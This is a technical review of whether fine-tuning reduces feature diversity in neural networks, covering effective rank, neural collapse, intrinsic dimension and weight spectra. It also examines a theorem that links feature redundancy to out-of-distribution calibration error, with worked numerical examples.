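The gains on ImageNet shrank in deeper networks, and from ResNet34 onwards the added layers reduced accuracy. With eight matrices per layer instead of four, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell back to 61.5%. Huh and colleagues conclude that a low-rank bias helps when the true relationship between inputs and answers is low-rank, which they think is often the case for natural images. They also conclude that too strong a bias hurts. Low rank may not fully explain the gains, however, because penalizing effective rank directly raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only 0.2 points.

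Other studies disagree about whether lower rank is better. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers* (2023) reports that adding linear layers improved both in-distribution and out-of-distribution generalization on synthetic data with low-dimensional structure. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) reports that, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks whose average logits had a lower effective rank usually generalized worse. There were exceptions in both directions, and the networks that generalized best had a low rank. How well the rank matches the task seems to matter more than the rank alone. These results also concern generalization, and a network can become more accurate without becoming better calibrated.

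Huh and colleagues trained their networks from scratch. Their conjecture compares networks of different depths, but fine-tuning usually leaves a network's depth unchanged, so the conjecture alone does not predict that fine-tuning lowers the rank.

The claim that fine-tuning lowers feature rank also assumes that the new task requires fewer directions than pretraining did. An experiment by Huh and colleagues makes this plausible, because the effective rank moved towards the rank of the task during training. A narrow fine-tuning task might therefore lower the rank of pretrained features, but a more demanding one might raise it. In their convolutional network on CIFAR-100, the effective rank of the weights first fell and then rose within a single run.

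### Neural collapse

A more specific reason to expect a loss of diversity comes from Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained three types of network on seven image datasets with the cross-entropy loss, and continued long after the networks classified almost all the training images correctly. The loss can still fall at that stage, because the probability of the right answer can move closer to 1. Four changes then occurred together:

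1. The feature vectors of each class shrank towards their mean, so that different pictures of a dog, for example, had almost the same features.
2. The class means spread out evenly. They ended up equally far from the overall mean and at equal angles to one another, as far apart as possible.
3. The head's weight vector for each class lined up with the mean of that class.
4. The network's answer became the class whose mean was nearest.

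One explanation is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Papyan and colleagues used throughout. Once every answer is right, the loss falls only if the right logit moves further above the others. Larger weights would widen this gap, but they would also increase the penalty. Moving the classes as far apart as possible and removing the variation within them widens the gap with a smaller penalty.

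If the classes are equally large, the K class means sum to zero when measured from the overall mean. Any one of them is therefore determined by the rest, so they span at most K − 1 directions. The means of three classes form a triangle in a plane, and those of four form a tetrahedron in three dimensions. When the means are evenly spread, the variance is the same in all K − 1 directions, so the effective rank is exactly K − 1.

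When an encoder with 768 features, such as RoBERTa-base, is fine-tuned on ten equally common classes, complete collapse leaves nine positive singular values and 759 zeros. Standardizing the features may make the nine values unequal but cannot add a tenth direction.

Partial collapse can be worked out in the same way. Suppose that the variance between classes is spread evenly over nine directions and the variance within classes over all 768. With the singular values scaled to average one, the result is:

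| Share of variance within classes | Effective rank | Smallest singular value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 768 | 1 |
| 50% | about 161 | 0.5 |
| 10% | about 19 | 0.1 |
| 1% | about 9.9 | 0.01 |
| 0% | 9 | 0 |

A real encoder's effective rank would start below 768 because its features are correlated. The table still shows that effective rank can fall steeply well before collapse is complete. When half the variance is within classes, the smallest singular value has halved, but the effective rank has dropped by almost 80%.

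Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy on test images and robustness to small, deliberate input changes improved during collapse. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports the opposite in several settings, where more collapse on training data went with worse performance on test data or new tasks. It also describes a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 whose features did not collapse in the same way on test images. The features' rank on training data can therefore understate their rank on new inputs.

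### When collapse is proved to be optimal

Most proofs of neural collapse use a simplified model in which the extractor can produce any feature vectors. In that model, the collapsed arrangement minimizes the regularized loss. Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*, extend part of this result to real network architectures. They prove that, with small weight decay and two additional constraints, it is optimal for within-class variation to vanish in every intermediate layer. A path of decreasing loss leads to such a state from almost any network that already fits the training data. The proof does not establish that gradient descent follows this path, or how long it would take.

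They also connect collapse to the rank of the weights. At the end of training, when the weights have stopped changing, the pull of weight decay on each weight matrix W exactly balances the gradient of the ordinary loss:

λW = −∇L

Here λ is the strength of weight decay. If an earlier layer gives all examples of a class the same features, the gradient is a sum of K rank-one matrices, so the gradient and W both have rank at most K. If the features still vary within classes, the distance from W to the nearest matrix of rank at most K is no more than a constant times that variation, divided by λ.

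The argument holds only if the weights have stopped changing and training uses weight decay. A short fine-tuning run may satisfy neither condition. Its weight matrices are still close to the pretrained ones, whose rank comes from a different and usually much longer training process. Galanti, Siegel and colleagues, in *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network*, found that the pressure towards low-rank weights grows with higher learning rates, stronger weight decay and smaller batches. Fine-tuning usually uses low learning rates, which would weaken this pressure.

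### Short runs and large vocabularies

Papyan and colleagues trained for 300 to 350 passes through the data, whereas fine-tuning a language model often takes only a few. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that collapse is a matter of degree and that signs of it appear before the training error reaches zero, so a fine-tuned model could still lose some diversity.

Theory for two-layer networks also suggests that the length of training matters. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) prove that features cluster around a few directions early in training when the initial weights are small. For one type of dataset, the bias towards simple features strengthens later in training. Their image experiments support the idea that features from the middle of training transfer better to OOD data. The amount of data may also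 matter. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) predict that networks rely on simple shortcuts when data are scarce and move to more complex features as data increase. This prediction may not apply to fine-tuning, where datasets are often small but the pretrained network already has complex features.

Next-token prediction differs from image classification in a more basic way, because every token in the vocabulary is a class. Gemma2-2B has over a hundred times as many classes as features, so the limit of K − 1 directions does not restrict the features. The class means also cannot form the even arrangement, which requires at least K − 1 dimensions.

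The training data do not fit the theory well either. Some tokens are far more common than others, and the training error cannot reach zero because the same text can continue in several ways. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) nevertheless reports that, across hundreds of language models, signs of neural collapse increased with model size and training and correlated with generalization. Features can therefore become more clustered without approaching the K − 1 limit.

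Narrow fine-tuning data could make the limit apply again. If a model were trained only to answer multiple-choice questions with A, B, C or D, complete collapse would leave four distinct feature vectors at the answer position, which differ along at most three directions. General instruction data contain far more varied answers.

### Low-rank changes to pretrained weights

Recent theory describes how the weights change during training, which is closer to the question of fine-tuning. Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, show that in a two-layer network with K outputs, the first layer changes mainly within a 2K-dimensional subspace. The proof assumes a squared-error loss, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, small initial weights and a fixed second layer. In experiments, they saw similar behaviour in deeper networks, with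 cross-entropy loss and with common optimizers such as Adam.

If the same held for fine-tuning on ten classes, the weights would change mainly within 20 dimensions. This would not make the features low-rank, because adding a matrix of rank 20 to a pretrained matrix of rank 768 leaves a rank of at least 748.

The effective rank could still fall a long way if the change made a few directions dominate. If a network uses 768 directions equally and fine-tuning makes the features ten times larger along nine of them, the effective rank without standardization drops from 768 to about 136. The other 759 directions are unchanged, and a linear probe could still use the information they carry, so a lower effective rank does not prove that fine-tuning has erased anything.

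In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) measured rank before and after further training, but in the weights of a toy model. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 67, then trained it to memorize 500 random examples as well. The effective rank fell in five of its nine weight matrices and rose in the other four. In one layer it fell from 48.1 to 41.4, and in the next it rose from 33.7 to 44.6.

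A second network, obtained by a different sampling method, started with much higher ranks in most layers. Its effective rank fell in all nine matrices, yet it kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, compared with about 75% for the first network. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its remaining rank. The size of the fall in rank was therefore a poor predictor of how much the network forgot.

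The low-rank bias and neural collapse are a plausible mechanism for the second link, especially in long training on a task with few classes. This explanation is weaker for SFT, which is usually short, starts from pretrained weights and has very many possible answers. Neither paper by Huh and colleagues measures how much diversity fine-tuning removes.

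## How much feature diversity fine-tuning removes

Researchers have looked for a loss of feature diversity in two ways. Some test whether fine-tuned features still support tasks other than the fine-tuning task, and they find clear losses, mainly in classifiers. Others compare the effective rank or a related measure before and after fine-tuning. In language models, these measures do not consistently fall, and some rise after broad instruction tuning.

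### Concept forgetting in image models

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, fine-tuned CLIP on ten image datasets and measured how each run affected the other tasks. For each test dataset D, they trained one linear head on the pretrained features and another on the fine-tuned features:

Δ(D) = probe accuracy on D after fine-tuning − probe accuracy on D before fine-tuning

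Mukhoti and colleagues call a negative value concept forgetting. CLIP can also classify images without a trained head, by comparing an image's features with the text encoder's features for each class name. They did not rely on this zero-shot accuracy, because fine-tuning only the image encoder can misalign the two encoders even if the image features still separate the classes.

The paper that introduced LDIFS also tested six other methods: ordinary fine-tuning, LP-FT, L2-SP (which penalizes weight changes) with two different starting heads, and two variants that also train the text encoder. The table gives the average Δ over the other tasks, in percentage points, for some of the datasets. The last column shows LDIFS.

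| Fine-tuning dataset | Classes | Ordinary fine-tuning | LP-FT | Probing, then L2-SP | Probing, then LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | −11.12 | −8.73 | −2.11 | −0.29 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | −8.76 | −6.02 | +1.49 | +2.64 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | −5.90 | −0.94 | +1.18 | +1.27 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | −5.72 | −3.75 | −0.85 | +1.32 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | −1.60 | −0.81 | +1.16 | +1.18 |
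| ImageNet (photographs) | 1,000 | −1.26 | −0.87 | −0.10 | +0.35 |

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the average on all ten datasets. The number of classes alone does not explain the size of the loss. Four datasets in the table have ten classes, so complete neural collapse would leave nine directions in each, but their losses range from 1.6 to 11.1 points. The content of the images probably matters too, since recognizing digits requires few of the visual patterns that other tasks depend on.

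Fine-tuning caused less forgetting in larger models. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered the average on five other datasets by 2.92 points for a medium-sized CLIP transformer and 2.33 for a large one. The same pattern held for models pretrained on images alone. These averages depend heavily on which datasets are tested. For the CLIP model in the table, fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered the average by 1.26 points across seven test datasets but by 3.02 across these five.

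LDIFS adds a penalty on changes in the features to the usual loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · average of ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀(x)‖²

Here Φ₀(x) and Φ(x) are the features of a training image x before and during fine-tuning, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Φ joins features from several layers because preserving only the last layer's features did little to reduce forgetting. The penalty uses only images from the fine-tuning data, yet it also kept features close to their pretrained values on other datasets. When LDIFS followed linear probing, the average change was positive for eight of the ten fine-tuning datasets. Accuracy on the fine-tuning task itself was slightly lower, at 96.95% on SVHN compared with 97.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

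### What a linear probe can detect

A drop in probe accuracy is stronger evidence of lost information than a large distance between old and new features. If fine-tuning only rotated or stretched the features, a new linear head could undo the change, and probe accuracy would stay about the same. A clear drop therefore means the features changed in a way that no linear head can reverse.

Fine-tuning can reduce feature diversity without reducing rank. Suppose the pretrained features are a and b, which take the values 1 and −1 independently and equally often, and another task is to predict a. A linear probe gets every example right. If fine-tuning replaces the features with b and the product ab, they are still uncorrelated with variance one, so the effective rank stays at 2 and the smallest singular value stays at 1. Multiplying the two new features still gives a, but a linear probe now gets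 at most three of the four combinations right.

Feature rank can fall without lowering probe accuracy, for instance if the lost directions are irrelevant to the test tasks. Concept forgetting is therefore good evidence that features became less useful for other tasks, but only indirect evidence that they became less diverse.

### Representational collapse in language models

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, made a similar argument about language models. They define representational collapse as "the degradation of generalizable representations of pre-trained models during the fine-tuning stage". In their view, fine-tuning reduces the wide range of information in the features to the smaller set that the immediate task needs. They tested this on RoBERTa with three designs, all based on GLUE, a collection of sentence-understanding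 tasks:

- They fine-tuned the model on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, then froze it and trained linear heads for six other tasks.
- They fine-tuned it on SST-2 and then on three other tasks in turn, and probed SST-2 after each step.
- They went through a cycle of four tasks three times, and probed each task before the model trained on it again.

Standard fine-tuning gave the worst features for all six tasks in the first experiment. In the second, its probe accuracy on SST-2 fell as training moved on to other tasks. The paper's own methods, R3F and R4F, did better. R3F adds small random noise to the input and penalizes any resulting change in the output probabilities. R4F also limits how much the head can amplify a change in the features.

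A follow-up study gives both probe scores and singular values, so it can test whether the two go together. Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, fine-tuned BERT-large, an earlier transformer with 1,024 features. Their method, REPINA, penalizes the part of a feature change that a chosen class of functions cannot undo:

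penalty = min over φ of Σ ‖f₀(x) − φ(f(x))‖²

Here f₀(x) and f(x) are the pretrained and current features. If φ can only be the identity function, any change to the features incurs a penalty. If φ is a small neural network, the features can change without penalty as long as φ can recover the old ones from the new.

Razdaibiedina and colleagues measured diversity as the geometric mean of the largest 5, 10 or 20 eigenvalues (equivalently, singular values) of the matrix of inner products between feature vectors. The probe scores below are averages over eight fine-tuning tasks, each followed by probes on 12 other tasks, and the diversity scores are averages over 13 tasks.

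| Method | Probe score | Diversity, top 5 | Diversity, top 10 | Diversity, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 39.4 | 396 | 92 | 14 |
| R3F | 38.5 | 397 | 93 | 13 |
| Re-initialized top layers | 44.0 | 425 | 90 | 13 |
| REPINA, identity | 48.1 | 584 | 134 | 22 |
| REPINA, small network | 47.1 | 463 | 91 | 13 |

REPINA with the identity function scored best on both measures. But the version with a small network raised the probe score by almost eight points, while its top-10 and top-20 diversity stayed about the same as with standard fine-tuning. Features can therefore become much more useful for other tasks even when this measure of diversity barely changes. R3F, which had reduced collapse in RoBERTa, scored slightly below standard fine-tuning here.

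The diversity score also depends on the length of the feature vectors. Lengthening all of them by 21% would raise every score by about 46% and leave the effective rank unchanged. The identity version raised the first two scores by 47% and 46%, so much of its apparent gain in diversity may come from longer vectors. The top-20 score rose more, by 57%, which suggests that the weaker directions grew slightly relative to the stronger ones.

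The fine-tuned features typically occupied only about 20 of the 1,024 dimensions, and the eigenvalues beyond these were close to zero. This fits the idea that narrow classification leaves few directions in use. But comparing fine-tuning methods does not show how many directions BERT used before fine-tuning, so the size of any drop is unknown.

### Effective rank before and after supervised fine-tuning

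Li and colleagues measured the effective rank of a language model throughout its post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. They used checkpoints of Tülu 3.1, an open assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B, and took the features at the last token in the last layer. Post-training had three stages:

1. SFT on a broad mixture of instructions and answers. The effective rank rose steadily.
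2. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer the better of two answers. The effective rank rose further.
3. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The effective rank fell steadily.

The second link of the explanation predicts a fall during SFT, so this result contradicts it, at least for this model and measure.

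The smallest singular value might still have fallen while the effective rank rose. Li and colleagues also fitted a power law to the spectrum, in which the i-th singular value is proportional to i^−α, and α fell during SFT. If the power law held for all 4,096 features of the Llama model, the ratio of the smallest to the largest singular value would be 4,096^−α, so it would have risen. A drop in α from 1.0 to 0.9, for example, would raise the ratio from 0.00024 to 0.00056. But a power law that fits most of the spectrum may fail at its very end, so this does not establish how the smallest singular value changed.

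A toy model may explain why the cross-entropy loss can raise the effective rank. Li and colleagues trained a small linear network in which some tokens were more common than others and there were fewer features than tokens. The effective rank first rose as the features for common tokens spread out, then fell when rarer tokens reused the same directions. During the rise, the network also became more confident about the common tokens, so confidence and feature diversity increased together. Under the proposed explanation, by contrast, confidence becomes excessive as diversity falls.

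Their experiments also suggest that the weaker directions matter. When they kept only the ten directions with the most variance in OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, accuracy on SciQ's multiple-choice science questions fell from 97.0% to 15.5%. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 96.6%. Losing the weaker directions could therefore do considerable damage, although, judging by effective rank, SFT did not cause such a loss in the Tülu checkpoints.

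Li and colleagues suggest that the rise during SFT reflects memorization of particular instructions, which would make the model less robust on OOD data. They tested this by fine-tuning OLMo-2-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining. Checkpoints with more pretraining had a higher effective rank and a lower ID loss after SFT, but their performance on OOD data did not improve in the same way. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational, and more pretraining changes much besides the rank.

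### Measurements across layers

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found almost no change in effective rank between the pretrained and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In both versions, effective rank rose after the first layer, stayed high through the middle layers and fell sharply in the last fifth, so the low rank near the output already exists before SFT.

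SFT changed the features of the 32-billion-parameter model most in the final layers. A similarity score between the pretrained and fine-tuned versions stayed above 0.98 until layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94. The average feature vector moved by less than 1 unit in most of the earlier layers, but by more than 12 in the last five. Even so, the effective rank of the final layers hardly differed from that of the pretrained model.

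Differences in method could explain why Li and colleagues found a rise and Zhao and colleagues did not. Zhao and colleagues averaged the features over all tokens in a text, which may hide changes at the last token. They also did not subtract the average feature vector before computing the effective rank. If this average accounts for 90% of the total and the remaining 10% is spread evenly over 100 directions, the effective rank is only 2.19. Reducing the 100 directions to 50 would lower it to 2.05, whereas it would fall from 100 to 50 if the average were subtracted first. Their measure could therefore miss a considerable loss of diversity, although their results show no sign of one.

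Their data are also insufficient to estimate the smallest singular value of the covariance matrix, σ_min. They used 1,000 texts per dataset for this type of measurement, fewer than the 13-billion-parameter model's 5,120 features, so σ_min computed from these texts is zero both before and after SFT.

Other studies find that SFT replaces many features. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared Qwen models before and after training using crosscoders, networks that learn a shared dictionary of features for two models. After SFT, many features appeared almost only in the fine-tuned model, and a considerable number appeared only in the original. Reinforcement learning left the dictionary mostly intact. Replacing old features with new ones can raise, lower or preserve the number of directions the model uses.

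Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, found a similar contrast for two unwanted behaviours, repetition and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes). They identified a small set of directions associated with each behaviour and followed them through training. SFT moved these directions considerably, whereas training on rewards mostly changed how often and how strongly the model used them. This evidence concerns where features move, so it relates more closely to the first link of the explanation than to the second.

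### Intrinsic dimension

Several studies measure intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed to describe where the feature vectors lie. It differs from effective rank when the vectors lie on a curved surface. Points on a circle, for example, have an effective rank of 2 but an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle describes each point.

A common estimator, TwoNN, compares the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the ratio of the second distance to the first is μ, and the points lie on a d-dimensional surface, then

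share of points with a ratio above μ = μ^−d

Half of the points in one dimension have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest, compared with only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions.

Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B with LoRA on 1,000 examples of a single task, such as classifying news articles or answering MMLU questions. They measured the intrinsic dimension of the features at the last token after each of 15 passes through the data. It sometimes fell early in training and then generally rose, with the largest changes in the later layers. The models tended to overfit after about four passes, so an ordinary short run might end during the early dip. Large gains in validation accuracy sometimes coincided with drops in dimension.

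Janapati and Ji also compared fine-tuning with in-context learning, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the weights do not change. Fine-tuned models had lower intrinsic dimensions but higher accuracy. They note that concurrent work on MMLU found higher dimensions after fine-tuning than with in-context learning, so it is unsettled which method produces higher dimensions.

On multiple-choice questions, a fall in dimension may reflect only the format of the answers. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) reports that the dimension in late layers was lower when the feature vectors clustered more clearly by answer letter. The information the model used to choose the letter may still be present in earlier layers, so a fall near the output does not mean that the model has lost it.

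Local intrinsic dimension rose more clearly during instruction tuning on diverse tasks. *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2024) measured it in a model every 300 steps, on two question-answering datasets. The dimension grew as training went on, but fell when accuracy temporarily dropped.

These results depend on the choice of test inputs. In an experiment from *Less is More* (2025), fine-tuning RoBERTa on Reddit posts clearly changed the intrinsic dimension for Reddit text but barely changed it for two collections of task-oriented dialogues. A change measured on in-distribution data may therefore be absent from the out-of-distribution data on which calibration gets worse.

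### Weight spectra and low-rank adapters

Some studies measure the rank of the weights, which is easier because it requires no test inputs. *GRRR* (2026) reports that SFT and reinforcement learning left the singular values of language models' weight matrices almost unchanged. In one case, the SFT update had a stable rank (another measure of how many directions it uses) of 382, but only 1.3% of that carried over to the rank of the weights.

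An unchanged weight spectrum is weak evidence that the features are intact, because a model can be severely damaged with little change in its spectrum. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) added random noise of the same size as a real fine-tuning update. The effective rank of the weights barely changed, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60% to 5%.

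The rank of the update (the new weights minus the old) depends strongly on the measure. For an SFT update to Qwen2.5-0.5B, Altaf found that the effective rank was 12% lower than for random noise and the stable rank was 78% lower. The update had a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, and the stable rank depends more on the strong ones. Updates from instruction data had about the same shape as those from Wikipedia articles or computer code, so an update's shape is weak evidence of what the model learned.

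The effective rank of a model's output head is also a poor guide to how fine-tuning will affect the model. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned OLMo models whose heads differed in effective rank. The amount of forgetting was largely independent of that rank, and some of the models with the lowest-rank heads performed best after fine-tuning.

Low-rank adapters such as LoRA limit the rank of each weight update, but a low-rank update to pretrained weights does not make the features low-rank. Full fine-tuning has no such limit. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a study of Llama-2-7B by Biderman and colleagues, in which explaining 90% of the variance in full fine-tuning's updates took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. Adapters may preserve features better than full fine-tuning does. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*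 (2026) describes evidence that instruction tuning with LoRA changes a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does. These comparisons concern weights and outputs, so they don't establish which method better preserves feature diversity.

### Narrow and broad fine-tuning compared

| Study | Model and fine-tuning data | Layer and measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukhoti and colleagues | CLIP; one of ten image datasets | Image features; linear-probe accuracy on other tasks | Falls by 1 to 11 points |
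| Razdaibiedina and colleagues | BERT-large; one classification task | Sentence features; largest eigenvalues | About 20 dimensions in use after fine-tuning |
| Janapati and Ji | Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B; one task, LoRA | All layers, last token; intrinsic dimension | Sometimes falls early, then generally rises |
| *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* | A language model; diverse instructions | Internal features; intrinsic dimension | Rises |
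| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B; broad instruction mixture | Last layer, last token; effective rank | Rises |
| Zhao and colleagues | OLMo2 and Mistral-7B; instruction data | All layers, average over tokens; effective rank | Almost unchanged |

The evidence for a loss comes mainly from studies of narrow classification, while studies of broad instruction tuning find either no change or an increase. This pattern is plausible because a classifier with ten classes needs few distinctions between inputs, whereas an assistant has to continue many kinds of text. But the studies also differ in many other ways, so the breadth of the data may not be the cause. The classifiers are mostly smaller and older models, and the clearest losses were found with probes, not measurements of rank. Even on narrow tasks, the larger Llama models ended with a higher intrinsic dimension more often than a lower one.

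A fair test would fine-tune the same model on narrow and broad data for the same number of steps, then compute the full spectrum on both ID and OOD inputs. Existing measurements do not support the claim that effective rank generally falls in the broad SFT that Huang and colleagues want to explain.

### Feature diversity and the diversity of generated text

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested several families of language models and found that supervised fine-tuning narrowed the range of text they generated. They suggest this happens because the model neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgets some of what it learned in pretraining.

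Feature diversity is how much the feature vectors vary from one input to another. It differs from the diversity of generated text, which is how many different continuations a model produces for the same prompt. Changing only the head can change the diversity of generated text. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponential of the entropy of the probabilities, which is a smooth count of the options in use, is about 2.3. Doubling all the weights in the head lowers it to about 1.6 without changing the features.

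Klypa and Cherednichenko's remedy also acts on the output probabilities. Their loss function, TOFU, sharpens the model's probabilities and then applies the cross-entropy loss to the result. Because the sharpened probabilities fit the training answers sooner, the original ones can remain more spread out. TOFU also gives more weight to tokens that the model predicts poorly, so rare patterns have more influence. It increased the variety of the generated text and kept its quality high, although it has no term that measures or preserves feature diversity.

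Feature diversity and output diversity can move in opposite directions. SFT raised the effective rank in the Tülu checkpoints, although Klypa and Cherednichenko found that it generally makes text less varied. During RLVR, both seem to fall. When Li and colleagues gave the Tülu model 16 attempts at each problem from a mathematics competition, it solved more problems after RLVR than before. With 256 attempts, it solved fewer after RLVR, which suggests that it explored fewer approaches. Repetitive answers from a fine-tuned model are therefore not evidence that its features have become less diverse.

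## The error bound that connects feature diversity to calibration

Even if fine-tuning makes features less diverse, we still need to explain why this would make a network's probabilities less reliable. A small example shows how it could happen.

Suppose a classifier gets 95% of clear inputs right and 55% of ambiguous ones. One of its features separates the two kinds, so the head can assign a confidence of 0.95 to clear inputs and 0.55 to ambiguous ones. Fine-tuning then turns this feature into a copy of another, and the head has to assign both kinds the same confidence. If the fine-tuning data are half clear and half ambiguous, 75% of the answers are right, so a confidence of 0.75 is perfectly calibrated.

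Now suppose 80% of the test data are ambiguous. Accuracy is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 63%, but the confidence is still 0.75, so the model is overconfident by 12 points. If the model had kept the lost feature, its average confidence would have fallen to 0.63 along with the accuracy. In-distribution tests would not reveal the problem, because the model is calibrated on that data.

In the example, losing the feature leads to overconfidence only when the test data are harder than the fine-tuning data. If 80% of the test data were clear instead, accuracy would be 87% and the model would be underconfident by 12 points. The harm comes from the lost information rather than the redundancy. If fine-tuning had replaced the feature with random noise instead of a copy, the features could all be uncorrelated, with a smallest singular value of 1, and the model would be just as overconfident.

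### The theorem

Theorem 3.1 of Oh and colleagues is meant to make the connection general. It concerns binary classification, where a predictor h turns d features into a probability between 0 and 1:

ε_OOD(h) ≤ ε_ID(h) + d / σ_min + Δ + sampling term

- ε_OOD(h) is the mean squared difference, on OOD data, between h and a calibrated predictor h₀. Oh and colleagues call it the OOD calibration error.
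- ε_ID(h) is the same quantity on N examples of ID data.
- σ_min is the smallest singular value of the standardized features' covariance matrix, computed on ID data. The term d / σ_min, the diversity term, grows as the features become more redundant.
- Δ is the lowest total of ID and OOD error that any single predictor of the permitted kind can reach. It is large when no one predictor suits both kinds of data.
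- The sampling term allows for the finite number of examples. It shrinks as N grows and is larger for more flexible kinds of predictor.

The result is appealing because the first two terms on the right can be computed without OOD data. Oh and colleagues designed a fine-tuning method for CLIP to reduce both terms.

The calibration error in the bound is the mean squared difference from a calibrated predictor h₀, not the ECE. In the example above, a constant confidence of 0.75 and the pair 0.95 and 0.55 are both calibrated on the fine-tuning data, so either could serve as h₀. The pair is the natural choice because it gives the true probability for each input. The constant predictor then has a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04 on both ID and OOD data, while its ECE rises from 0 on ID data to 0.12 on OOD data. With this choice of h₀, the OOD ECE is at most the square root of ε_OOD (here 0.20), so a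 useful limit on ε_OOD would also limit the OOD ECE. But a model with an ID ECE of zero can still have a positive ε_ID.

A second inequality in the theorem has the same right-hand side and is supposed to bound classification error, but its left-hand side does not separate accurate predictors from useless ones. The left-hand side is the mean squared error of the probabilities, plus a measure of how close the calibrated probabilities are to 0 or 1, minus 1. If both labels are equally common, a predictor that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25 + 0.25 − 1 = −0.5. A predictor that is always certain and always right also scores 0 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

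### Where the diversity term comes from

The diversity term comes from *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022), which examines when two functions that agree on the training data must also agree on other data. Without restrictions, they need not agree. Dong and Ma prove that a two-layer network can output zero on all the training inputs and arbitrarily large values on inputs some distance away.

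They therefore study shifts in which each feature keeps its own distribution but the correlations between features change. Their example is predicting lightning storms from weather data. The rainy season coincides with low winter temperatures on the US west coast but not on the east coast, although the range of temperatures is similar.

A case with two features shows why correlation matters. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have standard normal distributions and a correlation of 0.9 in the fine-tuning data. The true probability of a positive label is 0.5 + 0.1x₁, but the model has learned 0.5 + 0.1x₂. (Both formulas leave the range from 0 to 1 only beyond five standard deviations, which almost never occurs.)

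When x₂ is 2, the model predicts a 70% chance of a positive label. In the fine-tuning data, x₁ then averages 1.8, so 68% of the labels are positive and the model is off by two percentage points. In new data where the features are uncorrelated, 50% of the labels are positive, so the model is off by 20 points. The mean squared difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones rises from 0.002 to 0.02.

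If the features had been uncorrelated during fine-tuning, the 20-point gap would have been present from the start, and training would have corrected it. The correlation hides the mistake but does not make it inevitable, because a model that had learned to use x₁ would be calibrated on both datasets even though its features are just as redundant.

Dong and Ma limit how much such a disagreement can grow. For any two functions f and g of the permitted kind,

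E_OOD[(f − g)²] ≤ (d / σ_min) · E_ID[(f − g)²]

In the example, d is 2 and σ_min is 0.1, so the disagreement can grow by a factor of at most 20. It grew by a factor of 10. If the correlation in the new data were −1, it would grow by exactly 20, so no lower limit would hold in this case.

The permitted functions are additive, which means that each is a sum of d functions of one feature each. The difference f − g is then also such a sum, u₁(x₁) + … + u_d(x_d). Suppose each part averages zero, and let S be the sum of their variances. The inequality follows in two steps:

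1. The square of a sum of d numbers is at most d times the sum of their squares. The mean squared disagreement on OOD data is therefore at most d × S. S is the same for both datasets because each feature keeps its own distribution.
2. On ID data the parts may nearly cancel, as 0.1x₁ and −0.1x₂ do above, which makes the disagreement much smaller than S. It cannot be smaller than σ_min × S if every pair of features has a joint Gaussian distribution.

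Guo and Zhang (2019) prove the inequality used in the second step in *Extreme Eigenvalues of Nonlinear Correlation Matrices with Applications to Additive Models*. They write each function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials suited to Gaussian variables. If two features have correlation ρ, their polynomials of degree m have correlation ρᵐ, and polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated. So transforming each feature separately cannot make the features more redundant than their ordinary correlations indicate.

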